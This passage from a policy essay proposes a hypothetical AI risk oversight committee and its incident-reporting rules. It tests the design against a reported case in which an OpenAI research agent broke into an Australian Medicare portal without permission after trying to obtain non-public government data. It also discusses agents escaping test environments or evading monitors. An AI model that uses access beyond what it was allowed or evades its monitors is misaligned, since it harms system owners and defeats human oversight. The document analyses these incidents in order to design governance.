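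Members should also publish their own estimates, with reasons, instead of negotiating a statement everyone can sign. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and readers were better off knowing that. If one member puts the chance of catastrophe in ten years at 1% and another at 30%, a consensus report on "significant uncertainty" would hide that disagreement, which is the most useful thing they could tell ministers. But ministers who want to do nothing will quote the 1%. And no appointment rule can do much about beliefs that specialists share because they trained together, including the belief that the risk is large.

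### An illustrative committee

The AI Risk Committee described below is hypothetical. It can advise, but it cannot license or stop a model. The numbers come from the cases where possible, but several are rough guesses, and drafters can change them.

| Feature | Choice | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did ministers have all due regard to catastrophic AI risk, and did they use the information and powers they had? | The animal welfare test covers attention alone |
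| Reporting duty | Two reports a year, by 15 May and 15 November, and others when it chooses | Anthropic's 2026 risk reports came out in February and August, and METR's reviews of the second took 67 and 83 days |
| Information | A right to documents from departments and frontier developers | Anthropic could turn down METR's requests |
| Incident notices | A first notice within three days, a full account within 14 | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia |
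| Urgent reply | Seven days | News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office |
| Ordinary reply | 60 days, with no pause for recess | Select committees expect replies in two months |
| Members | Six, each serving one six-year term and working 60 days a year | The Animal Sentience Committee's six members have 15 to 20 days each |
| Appointment | By a joint committee of MPs and peers with an opposition chair | Bodies that belong to parliament have lasted best |
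| Staff | 20 | See below |
| Budget | £4 million a year, which Parliament sets for three years at a time | See below |

The committee would ask whether ministers had given catastrophic AI risk due regard, which is the usual test, and also whether they had used their powers to address it, because a minister could consider the risk carefully and still do nothing. Each department would have to produce its estimate of the risk, the options it considered and a list of the powers it needs but lacks. The remit would exclude copyright, jobs and bias, which matter but already have many advocates.

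The two reporting dates give the committee about three months to study each round of company reports, if Anthropic keeps to its timetable and other companies adopt it. The dates also mean that ordinary replies would come in mid-July and mid-January, when Parliament is normally sitting. The minister who chairs the Cabinet committee on AI, currently the prime minister, would reply.

A developer would have to send a first notice within three days of having reason to suspect that a model had entered an outside system without permission, escaped its test environment or evaded its monitors, even if it had caused no damage. The deadline is familiar, because UK data protection law already gives organisations three days to report most serious leaks of personal data. The notice would go to the committee and a government duty officer at the same time. This part of the design would be a small piece of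 regulation, because Parliament would have to make failure to report an offence. Without a penalty, the committee would hear only from developers who chose to report.

The committee could send ministers an urgent warning in confidence. It would publish the warning and their reply once the danger had passed, and within 30 days unless the joint committee agreed to a longer delay. Thirty days is generous, since the Australian government disclosed the breach within about five days of the prime minister's office learning of it.

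One member would leave each year, so no government could replace most of the committee quickly. Members could serve only one term, which would remove one reason to please whoever appoints them. Each would stay until a successor started, to avoid a long vacancy like the one that ended Israel's commission.

METR's eleven-week assessment is the best available guide to staffing. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or 27.5 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. Studying four developers twice a year at the same rate would take 220 person-weeks, about a year's work for five people. The committee would have more than one question to study at each developer, so it would need at least ten people for this work. Another five could keep a duty desk open day and night, and five more would examine departments and handle legal and office work.

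The Welsh commissioner's office runs on about £1.6 million with roughly 20 staff, an estimate based on the number it lost in 2024. That is about £80,000 per person, including all other costs. AI specialists are expensive, so doubling this to £160,000 gives £3.2 million for 20 staff. Six members working 60 days each at £500 a day, the rate for the Animal Sentience Committee's chair, would add £180,000. The remaining £620,000 of a £4 million budget would have to cover secure rooms, computing and lawyers. The committee could carry unspent money into the next year, which the Welsh commissioner can no longer do.

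This would cost at least eight times as much as the Animal Sentience Committee, and developers could still pay the best staff far more. Secondments from universities and audit offices would help a little.

### Running the Medicare breach through it

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th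 in America.

Suppose that Australia had already passed a law creating the AI Risk Committee, that OpenAI obeyed it, and that the committee took two days to write an urgent warning.

| Date in Australia | What happened | What would have happened under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | Nothing, because nobody has noticed |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | The three-day clock starts, at the latest |
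| 15 August | Nothing known | OpenAI's first notice reaches the committee and the government |
| 17 August | Nothing known | The committee sends ministers an urgent warning |
| 24 August | Nothing known | Ministers' reply is due |
| 26 August | Nothing known | OpenAI's full account is due |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | The agency has known for 26 days |
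| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later | No change |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | It could have done this around 19 August |
| 16 September | The agency is still dealing with the breach | The committee must publish its warning |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | They have known since 17 August |
| 24 September | The breach is public by now | The public has known for eight days |

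With the duty desk, ministers would have known 33 days sooner that an AI agent had broken into a government computer, and the agency could have begun closing the security hole about four weeks sooner. The news would not have sat in a public inbox.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The committee could also have used its information power to require OpenAI to list every Australian system that its agents had entered or tried to enter, so the government would not have depended on what the company chose to mention.

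A reporting body is best suited to examining the nine days inside government. It could ask why Services Australia had no direct line for AI companies, why the AI Safety Institute heard so late, and which minister would fix both problems. Its recommendations would be easy to carry out, and a government embarrassed by the delay would probably accept them. But the government had already set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review without prompting from a committee, so an evaluator should not give a committee much credit if the government accepted its recommendations.

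The design would not have shortened the longest delay. The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, which it found by reviewing billions of past runs. If developers have to report only what they know, they can benefit from not looking. The law could require them to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals, but deciding how often and how thoroughly they search, and inspecting the results, is a regulator's job.

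OpenAI could also have disputed when the time limit began. The documents show only that it had recorded the incident by 12 August, so it may have suspected something earlier. "Reason to suspect" is a better trigger than "confirmed", but proving what a company suspected on a particular day would still require its internal messages.

The notice depends on what the agent did, whatever the damage, because a lawyer might otherwise object that the breach had nothing to do with catastrophe. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The desk probably wouldn't be overwhelmed by notices of break-ins, since Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four, though reports of agents evading monitors might be more common.

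Geography is harder to deal with. A committee that existed only in Britain might have received OpenAI's notice about an Australian portal, so the law should let such a committee warn other governments at once. A company with few Australian customers might have ignored a committee that existed only in Australia.

The agent also took only about an hour to get in. If it had been attacking a hospital network or a laboratory, a notice three days after discovery would have come too late. Stopping such an attack requires controls inside the company, such as cutting off an agent's access to the open internet during risky work. A regulator could order these controls, but this committee could only recommend them.
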